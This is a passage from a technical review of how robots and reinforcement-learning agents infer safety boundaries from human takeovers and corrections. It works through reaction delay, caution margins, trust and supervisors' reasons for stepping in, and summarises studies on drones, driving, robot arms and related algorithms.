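and the method treats the step as unsafe if this is below one half. Suppose the delivery robot often waits at a crossing before making a turn that the evaluator rejects. If the waiting occurs in three safe segments and seven unsafe ones, the estimate is 30%, and the robot learns to avoid waiting as well as turning.

An unsafe step never occurs in a segment marked safe, so with enough accurate labels the method may forbid some safe steps but will not permit unsafe ones. Longer segments tend to make it forbid more safe steps, and only single-step segments are guaranteed to prevent this error.

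In the experiments, a program with access to the true rules supplied the labels. One label per episode was enough in seven benchmark tasks that limited an agent's position or speed. In tasks with small obstacles, which the agent touched only briefly, the researchers labelled every step. They also labelled every step in a driving simulator, because the untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the learner no safe segments for comparison. In seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, the method came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the rules.

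The cause of an intervention probably lies shortly before it, which narrows the search for the step at fault. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examined how far back the evidence reaches, using 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm. One model assumed that the arm's behaviour became less acceptable with each tenth of a second before the correction, and learned only by comparing neighbouring moments. Another made the same assumption but compared any two moments in the run-up. When the learned values were used to predict how soon a person would step in, the average error was 0.94 seconds with neighbouring moments and 1.14 seconds with any two. Comparing neighbouring moments was also better on average for inferring the arm's intended goal, though that difference was within the margin of error.

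Wang and Fitzgerald suggest that the timing of a correction is better evidence of local changes in acceptability than of how the whole run ranks. This fits the 10-metre line, where almost all the information about the boundary came from the last metre. The study tested only predictions and did not use the learned values to control a robot.

### How far one correction generalises

A learner's assumptions about the boundary's shape determine what it can infer from a correction in one place about another place. Given the example's assumption that everything beyond the boundary was forbidden, the takeover at 7 metres on the 10-metre line also ruled out the last 3 metres, which the robot never entered. If the supervisor might instead have been protecting a single flower bed, the takeover would be little evidence about whether 9 metres was forbidden.

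Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, assume very little about shape. A person watches flights by a drone and ends any that become unsafe. The learner draws a ball of radius R around each state where a flight ended, and treats all the balls together as the suspected forbidden region. To choose R for N stops and a permitted miss rate ε, it

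1. finds the distance from each stop to the nearest other stop,
2. sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and
3. takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 20%, R is the 21st smallest distance. If future flights resemble the earlier ones, the region contains at least 80% of the states in which the person would stop them, on average over possible sets of training flights. With N stops, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), which is about 4% for 25 stops.

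How far one stop generalises thus depends on how close the stops are to each other. If they are far apart, the balls are large and may include many safe states. Feldman and colleagues reduce this problem by also using states from flights that the person accepted. They subtract the distance to the nearest accepted state from the distance to the nearest stop, and raise an alarm when the result is low. In simulated flights around obstacles, this produced fewer false alarms than using the stops alone. Nearby accepted states help locate the boundary more precisely for the same reason as on a line.

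Xie and colleagues make stronger assumptions, but how strong depends on the features used to describe the boundary. The pendulum's boundary is a straight line with two unknown weights, so one correction can change it everywhere. The drone's boundary is a sum of 20 bumps at different positions. Each bump's influence falls to 44% 2 units from its centre and to less than 1% at 5 units, so a correction near the top of the gate has almost no effect on the boundary 5 units below.

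Broad features let an agent apply a correction to more situations, but they also spread mistakes. If the delivery robot assumes that the same distance from the kerb applies everywhere, a single takeover beside a busy road may keep it from using a narrow pavement on a quiet street. If it applies each takeover only close to where it happened, it may need one on every street.

### Regions the agent never visits

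All the targets in Xie and colleagues' drone game were higher than the gate, so the drone climbed as it approached, and most corrections came near the gate's top edge. The average of the learned boundaries matched that edge but not the bottom one. The trials still counted as successes, but the researchers expect the drone to fail if its target is below the gate.

Silence can't fill this gap because it gives no information about places the drone never went. Even along a path the agent takes, a small forbidden region may fall between checks. If the 10-metre line contains a forbidden stretch only 20 centimetres long, checks one metre apart will miss it about 80% of the time. *Activized Learning* (2011) discusses this difficulty for learners that choose their own questions. A binary search needs one point on each side of a boundary, so it can't start if every label so far is negative. In that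 case, the simple algorithm in that paper reports that the region doesn't exist.

Feldman and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps. They trained their warning system on drone flights that started on one side of a room and tested it on flights from both sides. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, misses increased sharply as more of the test flights started on the other side, where the drone hit different obstacles. When a quarter of the training flights started on that side, the miss rate stayed close to 5% regardless of the mix of test flights. A moderate number of examples of each kind of failure was enough, but the system couldn't predict kinds that were absent from its training data.

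Learning from corrections can lead an agent into unfamiliar situations. The original drone controller collided in 52% of simulated flights. When the researchers made it avoid the region learned from 25 stops, it collided in 32% of 50 test flights, and the collisions moved to the corners of the obstacles, which the learned region didn't cover. A different controller, which switched to following an earlier safe flight whenever its plan entered the suspected region, collided in 14% of flights. It returned to places where the person had already accepted the drone's behaviour, so it depended less on locating the boundary exactly.

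An agent can also ask for feedback where it has none. Chirra and colleagues show the evaluator only runs that contain enough states missing from the earlier feedback. In their comparison, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, with a similar number of queries. The method still covers only states that the current policy reaches. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) changes the task itself by selecting new start and goal positions for demonstrations. These are as close as possible to a suspected forbidden area while remaining probably safe, so that the person has to show a way around it. Xie and colleagues recommend a similar change to the drone game, with lower targets that would give people a reason to correct the drone near the bottom of the gate.

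## How do late and early interventions shift the boundary the agent infers?

On the 10-metre line, the supervisor took over as soon as a check showed that the robot had passed the boundary. A reaction delay moves the takeover further along the line, and a caution margin moves it closer to the start.

Suppose the boundary lies θ metres along the line and the robot drives at a steady speed v. The person decides to step in m metres before the boundary (the caution margin) and acts d seconds later (the reaction delay). The robot covers another v·d metres in that time, so the takeover comes at

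x = θ − m + v·d.

The table shows what happens if the robot treats x as the boundary. The true boundary is at 7 metres, and the robot drives at 1 metre per second.

| Supervisor | Margin m | Delay d | Takeover at | Robot's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, no margin | 0 | 0 | 7.0 m | None |
| Slow | 0 | 0.8 s | 7.8 m | 0.8 m too permissive |
| Cautious | 1.5 m | 0 | 5.5 m | 1.5 m too restrictive |
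| Slow and cautious | 1.5 m | 0.8 s | 6.3 m | 0.7 m too restrictive |

In the last row the two errors partly cancel. At about 1.9 metres per second they would cancel completely, and above that speed the same supervisor would make the robot too permissive. Averaging over more takeovers removes random scatter but not the constant shift of v·d − m.

Delay also makes the lack of intervention just before a takeover misleading. The slow supervisor objected when the robot passed 7 metres but didn't intervene for another 80 centimetres, which the log records as driving without an intervention. Expert Intervention Learning guards against this by labelling the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad.

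If the robot doesn't know how long the delay is, it also loses precision. Suppose the supervisor watches continuously and has no margin, but the delay could be anything from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. A takeover at 7.8 metres then means the boundary is somewhere between 6.5 and 7.5 metres. The robot would get an equally wide range from a supervisor who reacts instantly but checks only once per metre.

### What a change of speed reveals

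The robot can learn more by driving at different speeds. The simplified derivation below assumes a straight path, a steady speed on each drive, and a person who knows where the boundary is and whose habits don't change.

If the margin is a fixed distance, plotting the takeover point against speed gives a straight line with slope d and a value of θ − m at zero speed. The robot can therefore work out the delay d, but it can't separate the boundary θ from the margin m. A boundary at 7 metres with a margin of 1.5 metres produces the same takeovers as a boundary at 5.5 metres with no margin.

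A person may instead step in when the robot is a certain time τ away from the boundary. The margin is then v·τ metres, and the equation becomes

x = θ + v·(d − τ).

At zero speed this gives θ itself, because a margin measured in time shrinks to nothing as the robot slows down. The robot can now find the boundary, but it learns only the difference between the delay and the margin. With θ = 7 metres and d = 0.8 seconds, the two kinds of supervisor compare as follows:

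| Margin | Takeover at 0.5 m/s | Takeover at 1.5 m/s | Slope | Value at zero speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 5.90 m | 6.70 m | d = 0.8 s | θ − m = 5.5 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 6.65 m | 5.95 m | d − τ = −0.7 s | θ = 7 m |

A line that falls with speed rules out a pure distance margin, because a delay can't be negative. A rising line fits either a distance margin or a time margin shorter than the delay. If the person compensates for their delay by stepping in exactly d seconds early, the takeover point doesn't change with speed, and a robot that assumed a distance margin would conclude that the person reacts instantly. If the margin included both a fixed distance and a fixed time, the robot again couldn't determine the boundary.

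This method also needs many takeovers. If they scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a metre, ten takeovers at each of the two speeds give an estimate of the value at zero speed with a standard error of 25 centimetres. Reducing that error to 10 centimetres would take about 63 at each speed, and a robot that rarely needs correcting may never collect that many.

Separate measurements of reaction time can narrow the possibilities. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed company reports from tests of self-driving cars on Californian roads. Test drivers at both Google and Mercedes-Benz took control an average of about 0.83 seconds after an alert that the system had failed. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 11.5 metres in that time. The standard deviations were 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz, so correcting every takeover by the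 average would still leave large errors. These times are also measured from the alert. A supervisor who gets no alert has to notice the problem first, and any time this takes delays the takeover further.

To separate the boundary from a distance margin, the robot needs evidence of what would have happened without the takeover. Dixit and colleagues report that Google simulated this for 69 takeovers its drivers had started themselves and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. Google considered the other 56 necessary for safety too, for reasons such as traffic lights, traffic laws, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Simulation can show where collisions begin, but a supervisor's forbidden region may include much more than collisions.

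### A model of cautious stopping

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed margin with a probability of stopping that rises as danger approaches. Each action a in state s has a danger c(s, a), which is zero or more. A person who sees the agent in state s stops it with probability

P(stop | s) = 1 − exp(−α · E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]).

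The sum adds up the danger at each future step t, and E is the average over what the agent might do from s onwards. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much distant danger counts, and α determines how strongly the person reacts to the total. When either is larger, the person stops the agent earlier.

Suppose the agent is certain to reach a single hazard with c = 1 in n steps. The sum is then γⁿ, and the probability of a stop at that moment is:

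| Steps to the hazard | α = 1, γ = 0.8 | α = 3, γ = 0.8 | α = 1, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 28% | 63% | 60% |
| 0 | 63% | 95% | 63% |

If the person decides again at every step whether to stop the agent as it approaches from far away, about half of all stops come at least 9 steps before the hazard in the first case, 14 in the second and 212 in the third. Tripling α adds only five steps to the typical margin, while a small change in γ can add hundreds. Because the margin is measured in time steps, the person stops a faster agent farther from the hazard.

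Poletti and colleagues model the danger as a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and use Bayesian inference to estimate the weights. The learner starts with a prior that makes small dangers more probable than large ones, and updates it using both the stops and the runs without a stop. An exact calculation would be difficult, so the learner uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes to the weights and tends to keep those that make the recorded feedback more probable.

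A case with one hazard shows how timing affects the estimate. Let its danger c have an exponential prior with a mean of 1, and let α = 1 and γ = 0.8. If the person sees the agent n steps from the hazard, the new mean is

1 + 1/(1 + γⁿ) after a stop, and 1/(1 + γⁿ) after silence.

The learner infers greater danger from an earlier stop. A stop at the hazard raises its estimate to 1.50, a stop five steps away raises it to 1.75, and a stop ten steps away raises it to 1.90. If the person doesn't intervene at five steps, the estimate falls to 0.75. The learner overestimates the danger if the person is more cautious than the assumed α and γ imply, and underestimates it if the person reacts slowly. The formula has no term for reaction delay, so the learner can attribute a late stop only to less caution or less danger.

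The agent can't infer α and c separately from stops either, because only their product appears in the formula. A nervous person watching a mild hazard and a calm person watching a severe one may behave identically. The ambiguity matters because the agent chooses its policy by subtracting the estimated danger from its reward, so the scale of c determines how much reward it will give up to stay safe.

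In the simulated test, an agent moved around a plane with one goal and five fixed hazards. Poletti and colleagues first trained it for 500 rounds to reach the goal quickly, ignoring the hazards. It then had 100 interactions with a simulated teacher that gave ten pieces of feedback each time. After this training, the agent collected about five times as much reward as the best of three agents that had trained without a teacher for up to 5,500 rounds. However, the teacher followed the stopping formula exactly, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a person who behaves differently.

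A survey of 100 volunteers addressed that question more directly. Each volunteer watched nine videos of an agent that had learned without a teacher and could hit at most one hazard per video. They reported whether they would stop the agent and, if so, at which time step. The researchers compared these answers with the formula's predictions for four videos, keeping α at 1 and trying γ at 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. In three of the four, the median answer was close to the prediction for at least one value of γ, but no value fitted the second video.

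The three successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison allowed a different γ for each video. A person's caution should be roughly the same from one video to the next, so a stricter test would estimate γ from some videos and predict the answers for the others. The formula depends on what the person expects the agent to do next, so it may have failed in the other episode because viewers who saw only the agent's movements expected something different from what its policy implied.

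### Correcting for delay

A learner can allow for an uncertain delay by spreading the blame over several recent steps. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that does this. A person trains the agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and chooses the action with the best predicted feedback.

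In their version of Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds. A trainer couldn't respond to one action before the next began. TAMER therefore assumes that each key press refers to a single earlier step and gives every recent step a share of the credit, equal to the probability that it was the one the trainer meant:

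credit for a step = ∫ f(x) dx, from the step's end to its start, measured in seconds before the key press.

Here f is the probability density of the trainer's delay. Knox and Stone always set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, because people can't respond faster than that. For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. With steps of exactly 0.15 seconds, the credit is:

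| Time of the step before the key press | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 37.5% |

The latest step gets none of the credit, but RLIF puts its entire penalty there, so at this speed it would always begin by penalising an action the person couldn't have been reacting to.

Nineteen people trained the car. On average, TAMER learned faster than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm during the first five attempts, after which the better-tuned version of that algorithm caught up. Knox and Stone did not test TAMER without the spreading of credit, so the result doesn't show how much it contributed. The density would also need to be wider for takeovers, since moving a hand to a steering wheel takes longer than pressing a key. Spreading the blame corrects only for delay, so if a cautious person takes over early, it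 moves the inferred boundary even further back.

In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) don't assume they know the delay. They reason that a late takeover distorts the next few seconds of driving, but the car usually still ends up where the person wanted it. They therefore divide the policy into two parts. One predicts a sub-goal, a compact description of the state the car should reach k steps later, and the other chooses the action that leads there.

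The program trains the predictor without labeled sub-goals, using the state the car reached k steps later as the correct answer. The predictor learns to produce something close to that state and far from a randomly chosen one. If k is too small, the sub-goal still lies within the distorted stretch, and if it is too large, the car can't work out how to get there. In a driving simulator running at four steps per second, the researchers tried values of k from 1 to 15 and got the best results with 5, or 1.25 seconds. This value is a compromise between the two problems, not a measurement of the supervisor's delay.

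Bi and colleagues also rewrote part of the record, a technique they call backtracking. When a person takes over, the program goes back a set number of steps to an action assumed to be acceptable, then replaces the actions in between with a gradual transition to the person's first action. For example, if the steering was straight four steps earlier and the person turned the wheel to −0.4, the three steps in between might become −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The policy thus learns to begin the correction before the person did. However, the replacement actions are guesses, which Bi and colleagues describe as a limitation.

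Sub-goals and backtracking each increased the time and distance the simulated car drove without an intervention, and combining them worked best. A small real truck driving among pedestrians needed fewer interventions as training with backtracking went on, but that experiment didn't use sub-goals or compare backtracking with another method. Both techniques make the policy less sensitive to late corrections without estimating where the boundary is.

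After each takeover in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the expert rates how late it was on a four-level scale. Level 1 means a minor mistake, and level 2 means a crash within ten steps or a similarly serious error. Level 3 means that only an immediate takeover can help, and level 4 means that the car has crashed or can no longer avoid a crash.

The program then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of 30 steps. It assumes that a stretch where the expert took over at tolerance level 3 has a higher cost than one the expert let pass at level 3 or below. It makes no such assumption when the expert was stricter in the stretch with the takeover, because they may have tolerated worse driving in the other.

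When the researchers replaced the expert's answers with the level of tolerance they had asked the expert to aim for, the share of failed test drives on the simulated highway rose from 34% to 58%, still below HG-DAgger's 85%. When the program learned from the comparisons alone, without also learning costs from the expert's own actions with random errors added, 99% of drives failed.

### When the supervisor is mistaken

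So far we have assumed that the person knows where the boundary is. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) considers supervisors who misjudge what a robot can do. A robot is safe if it can still avoid every obstacle, which depends on how sharply it can turn. Someone who underestimates its turning ability will step in while it is still safe, so their interventions reveal what they believe to be safe.

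In the experiment, simulated robots moved at 3 units per second and could turn at up to 1 radian per second, so their smallest turning circle had a radius of 3 units. One participant's interventions fitted a maximum turning rate of 0.75 radians per second, which gives a radius of 4 units. Suppose such a robot heads straight for a flat barrier that extends 1 unit to the side of its path. The robot has to start turning 2.24 units away, but this participant would expect it to start 2.65 units away. On the 10-metre line, this kind of error would look just like a larger caution margin.

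McPherson and colleagues can partly separate the two because the robots approach obstacles from different positions and directions, and a wrong turning rate changes the shape of the believed safe region as well as its size. For each candidate rate, their program calculates how much clearance the robot could still have kept each time the person intervened. It chooses the rate for which these values vary least and takes their average as the person's margin. The method treats the remaining variation as observation error and differences in reaction time, so it allows for inconsistent delays, but a constant delay would appear as a smaller margin.

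Participants first drove a robot themselves for a minute, then chose when to intervene as robots approached obstacles. Of the 440 interventions analysed, 397 (90%) came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. A learner that treated every state where someone intervened as physically unsafe would nearly always be wrong. The experiment may overstate how common early interventions are, because the researchers excluded anyone whose estimated safe region wasn't entirely inside the true one. This removed people who thought the robots were more agile than they were. A robot that learned from those people would be too permissive.

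The participants then supervised teams of robots that failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. Their job was to remove obstacles that the robots had missed. The researchers counted a removal as a false alarm if all the robots nearby had already detected the obstacle:

| When the robots turned away from obstacles | False alarms per trial |
|---|---|
| At the true limit of safety | 12.54 |
| At the limit learned from the participant | 7.31 |
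| At the true limit for an obstacle twice the size | 4.68 |

Learning the participant's beliefs reduced false alarms by about 42%, close to the 45% the model had predicted from the earlier interventions. But doubling the size of the obstacles worked at least as well. For 9 of 11 participants, the robot took shorter detours with the learned limit than with the doubled obstacles. Still, participants showed no clear preference for the learned limit, and they did not report trusting it significantly more than the true limit.

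Whether a robot should adopt a person's mistaken boundary depends on its purpose. It should learn what the person believes if the aim is to avoid unnecessary interventions, but it needs other evidence if the aim is to avoid collisions. Statistical guarantees don't remove the need to choose between these aims. Feldman and colleagues note that the region they learn from stopped drone flights reflects the person's level of caution. To add a deliberate margin, they suggest marking a recorded state several steps before each failure as unsafe.

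### How trust moves the margin

People change how early they step in as they get to know an agent. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes test pilots supervising an aircraft that could taxi and take off by itself. They intervened when the trust they needed exceeded the trust they had. The trust they needed rose during the take-off run, as risk and workload increased, and changed when they became impatient with the aircraft's gentle taxiing. The researchers inferred this afterwards from flights they hadn't designed to measure trust, so the account is more useful as a description than as a test.

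People differ in how their trust responds to performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to 51 people supervising an autonomous robot. The models classed 59.2% of participants as ambivalent about its performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. A single rule for how a margin shrinks with experience is therefore unlikely to suit every supervisor.

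The margin may also change more for some actions than for others. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) studied a robot that clears a table while a person watches. The researchers expected people with little trust in the robot to step in when it reached for a glass or a can, where failure would be serious. A robot that ignored trust might conclude that it must never touch glasses.

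Road tests provide some indirect evidence of the same effect. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers took over on their own initiative more often in months when the system failed more often (a correlation of 0.73), which they attribute to lost trust. Difficult roads or immature software could equally have caused both. Reaction times grew longer as the companies' cars covered more miles, but the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* asked experts to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved. The experiment therefore assumed growing trust, though asking for a new label after each takeover lets the learner keep track of it.

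Suppose the boundary on the 10-metre line stays at 7 metres, the delay is 0.8 seconds and the robot drives at 1 metre per second. As the person comes to trust the robot, their margin shrinks from 1.5 metres to 0.5, which moves the takeover point from 6.3 metres to 7.3. A robot that treats the takeover point as the boundary therefore goes from being too restrictive to too permissive, and it may conclude that the person's standard has changed. If it then drives further without incident, the person may trust it more and step in even later. Giving recent takeovers more weight, as HG-DAgger does when it sets its doubt threshold, makes the estimate follow the person's trust more closely.

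Changes in trust can also distort a comparison between speeds. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second early in training, when the margin is 1.5 metres, and at 1.5 metres per second later, when the margin is 0.5 metres. The takeovers come at 5.9 and 7.7 metres. A robot that assumed a constant margin would estimate a delay of 1.8 seconds instead of 0.8. It can avoid this error by driving at both speeds in each stage of training, so that it compares takeovers made when the person's trust was about the same.

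## What makes people step in?

The calculations for delay and caution on the 10-metre line assumed that every takeover was a response to the boundary. Many learning methods similarly assume that a person sees a bad action and reacts to it. RLIF's simulated supervisor, for example, decides whether to intervene by comparing the agent's current action with an expert's.

A supervisor can also step in for other reasons. When a person takes over a delivery robot 40 centimetres from the kerb, the robot may have been about to do something the person would not accept however much time it saved, which is a prohibition. It may have been standing still while it worked out a route, which is inefficient but harmless. Or it may have been making good progress on a route the person wouldn't have chosen, which is a preference. The takeover is evidence about the forbidden region only if the reason was a prohibition.

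### The reasons people give

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they intervened. Seventeen Porsche employees each commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed but not its steering. After each intervention, the driver described aloud what they had done, why, and what they would have preferred. The study collected 3,335 annotated interventions over 4,334 kilometres, about one every 1.3 kilometres. The most common reason was personal preference, such as wanting to take a curve faster. Drivers also intervened in situations the system couldn't handle, such as red traffic lights, and when its map or sensor data was wrong.

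A learner that treated every accelerator press as a prohibition would infer that these drivers forbade slow cornering. But pressing a pedal takes little effort, so fewer interventions may come from preference when taking over is harder.

In the tunnel experiment in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could redirect it once in each. The robot had no rule to break, and participants stepped in because it had stopped, was stuck against a wall or was going back over explored ground.

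The robot covered more ground with help from experienced operators, but novices' help made no significant difference, and in one tunnel the robot did better alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8. An intervention is therefore evidence that the person expected the robot to do worse without help, but weaker evidence that it would have done worse.

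### Stalled progress

People's accounts of why they take over may be unreliable, so Teegavarapu and colleagues compared takeovers with measurements of what the robot was doing. Eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can and putting it in its place. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

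The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every state. The only reward was for completing the task, and each step of delay multiplied that reward by 0.99. A state 100 steps from success is worth about 0.37, and one 50 steps away about 0.61, so a rising value means the robot is getting closer to finishing.

The robot's actions looked much the same at takeovers as at other times. But the change in value over the steps leading up to a takeover was lower than elsewhere, for every participant and on every task. Typically the value had levelled off or begun to fall.

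The set-up favoured this result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the researchers explained the job in those words, participants were partly following instructions. The tasks also rewarded only success and contained nothing the arm had to avoid, so participants had few prohibitions to enforce.

### Why people wait

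Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, model a similar decision, made by a parent watching a child struggle with a task. At each moment the parent can wait or take over. Waiting costs c. The child's success is worth s to the parent, and finishing the job for the child is worth a smaller amount h. The parent doesn't know the child's chance of success at each attempt, but has an estimate p, which falls after every failure. One more attempt is worth allowing if

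p × (s − h) ≥ c.

Suppose the delivery robot is trying to climb a ramp while its supervisor watches. Let s = 1, h = 0.6 and c = 0.1, so the supervisor waits as long as p is at least 25%. If p starts at 50% and the supervisor updates it by the paper's rule, p falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 20% after three. The supervisor therefore takes over after the third failure, even if all three attempts were identical. In that case, a learner that examined only the last attempt could not distinguish it from the two that the supervisor let pass.

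The researchers tested the model with 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds had to put on unfamiliar hockey gear in 11 steps. Parents did more of the steps themselves when a step was hard or when they thought the child less capable. They did fewer if they had read that dressing teaches children useful skills. These results support the factors in the model. However, the study recorded which steps parents took over but not how long they waited, so it did not test the timing.

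### A simulated supervisor that watches progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for simulated supervisors. If V(t) is the value of the state at step t, then

P(takeover) = α if V(t) − V(t − k) < δ, and β otherwise.

The settings fitted to the human data were k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Because δ is negative, the rule registers a stall only when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 in nine steps. A robot that stood still would keep the same value, so the rule would not register a stall. The fitted rule therefore detects setbacks more than pauses, although the paper describes it as a model of stagnation.

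The researchers tested how well the rule predicted takeovers in data they had held back:

| Basis of the prediction | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The bottom row implies that takeovers made up about 8.4% of the steps. Given that figure, the progress rule's warning was about 2.3 times as common at takeovers as at other steps, and the action rule's warning was about 1.4 times as common. Progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of its warnings were false alarms. Much of what made these eight people step in remains unexplained.

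The rule did better at predicting which learning methods would work with real people. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors and measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human ranking exactly, so ρ = 1. Swapping two neighbouring methods would have reduced it to 0.94. The supervisor that judged single actions was too favourable to HG-DAgger.

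A random ordering of six methods has a 1 in 720 chance of matching a given ranking. But two of the six methods were versions of the paper's own algorithm, and two others failed with real supervisors, so parts of the order may depend on small differences. The success rates could also differ even though the rankings matched.

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

The same data suggest that the corrections were not always improvements. By the reference policy's estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The average action during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in.

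These figures may be too harsh, because a person who plans to grasp an object from the left scores badly if the reference policy grasps it from the right, even though both ways work. People and trained policies did favour different solutions in the study. Still, *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers as data of mixed quality when people control humanoid robots.

Their algorithm, Q-OIL, therefore treats the person's actions as suggestions worth exploring. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b on top of the task's reward r. To keep the bonus from rewarding provocation, Q-OIL uses two value estimates, which it trains towards different targets:

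task estimate: r + γ × (task estimate of the next step)

optimistic estimate: r + b + γ × (task estimate of the next step).

The policy uses the optimistic estimate to choose actions. But both targets take their future value from the task estimate, which contains no bonuses, so a bonus counts only at the step that earned it.

Suppose b = 0.025, γ = 0.99 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. With a single estimate, the action that provoked the takeover could gain as much as 0.45 in value, nearly half the reward for completing the task, if the policy had learned to copy the person. With two estimates, that action gains nothing, and each of the person's actions gains 0.025. The bonus also fades on its own as the robot improves, because takeovers make up a shrinking share of the data.

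In simulation, success stayed about the same for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, but a version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew. The researchers also used the method to improve a pretrained policy for a real two-armed robot. After training with the bonus, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials. After the same training without the bonus, it never completed the task. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates over ten trials were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it. In both tasks, people controlled the robot for a smaller share of the training when it included the bonus.

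Q-OIL doesn't treat a takeover as evidence against what the robot was doing. This makes sense if the person was only helping a slow robot along. But if the person was enforcing a prohibition that the task's reward doesn't include, Q-OIL has the same weakness as copying recoveries.

### Which movements prompt a correction

A group at Yale studied physical corrections, in which a person grabs the arm and moves it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them, the arm would have succeeded alone in 25% of its 64 attempts, and for the other half in 75%:

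| | Poor robot (25%) | Good robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Average share of the path left at a correction, when the arm moved efficiently | 4.6% | 14.2% |

People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, and more often when it didn't need correcting. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people who trust a robot more should leave a smaller margin of caution. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. A learner therefore can't assume that supervisors will always wait longer to step in as it improves.

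The researchers told participants in this study that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The robot actually followed fixed plans, and everyone received the full bonus. The experiment compares how people treat good and poor robots, but it can't show how one person's corrections change as a real learner improves.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed a larger dataset from this experiment, with 120 participants, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrected motions. They trained a network to predict when the first correction in an attempt would come. The network used seven features of the arm's motion, including its distance from the correct hole, whether it was heading straight there and how steadily it kept its direction. Another feature, path efficiency, tracks the distance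 already travelled plus the shortest distance remaining, a total that stays constant while the arm moves straight towards the hole and grows otherwise.

The network predicted corrections better with all seven features than with path efficiency alone. The researchers then removed one feature at a time. Removing path efficiency worsened predictions for all but the earliest group of corrections, and removing the heading worsened them for corrections partway through the motion. Steadiness mattered only when the analysis included corrections at the very end. No single feature was decisive, perhaps partly because several of them measure similar things.

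Removing the arm's distance from the hole improved the predictions. This largely agrees with the other study's finding about stalled progress, because progress is a change over time and distance only measures where the arm is. An arm far from the hole may still be approaching it well. Heading and path efficiency both indicate whether the arm is getting closer.

### What timing adds to the correction

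The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. If the arm is carrying a red block towards the blue hole and someone grabs it soon after it turns that way, blue is probably not the goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald combined this evidence with where the person took hold of the arm and how they first moved it:

P(goal) ∝ P(time of correction | goal)^0.8 × P(grip and first movement | goal)^0.2.

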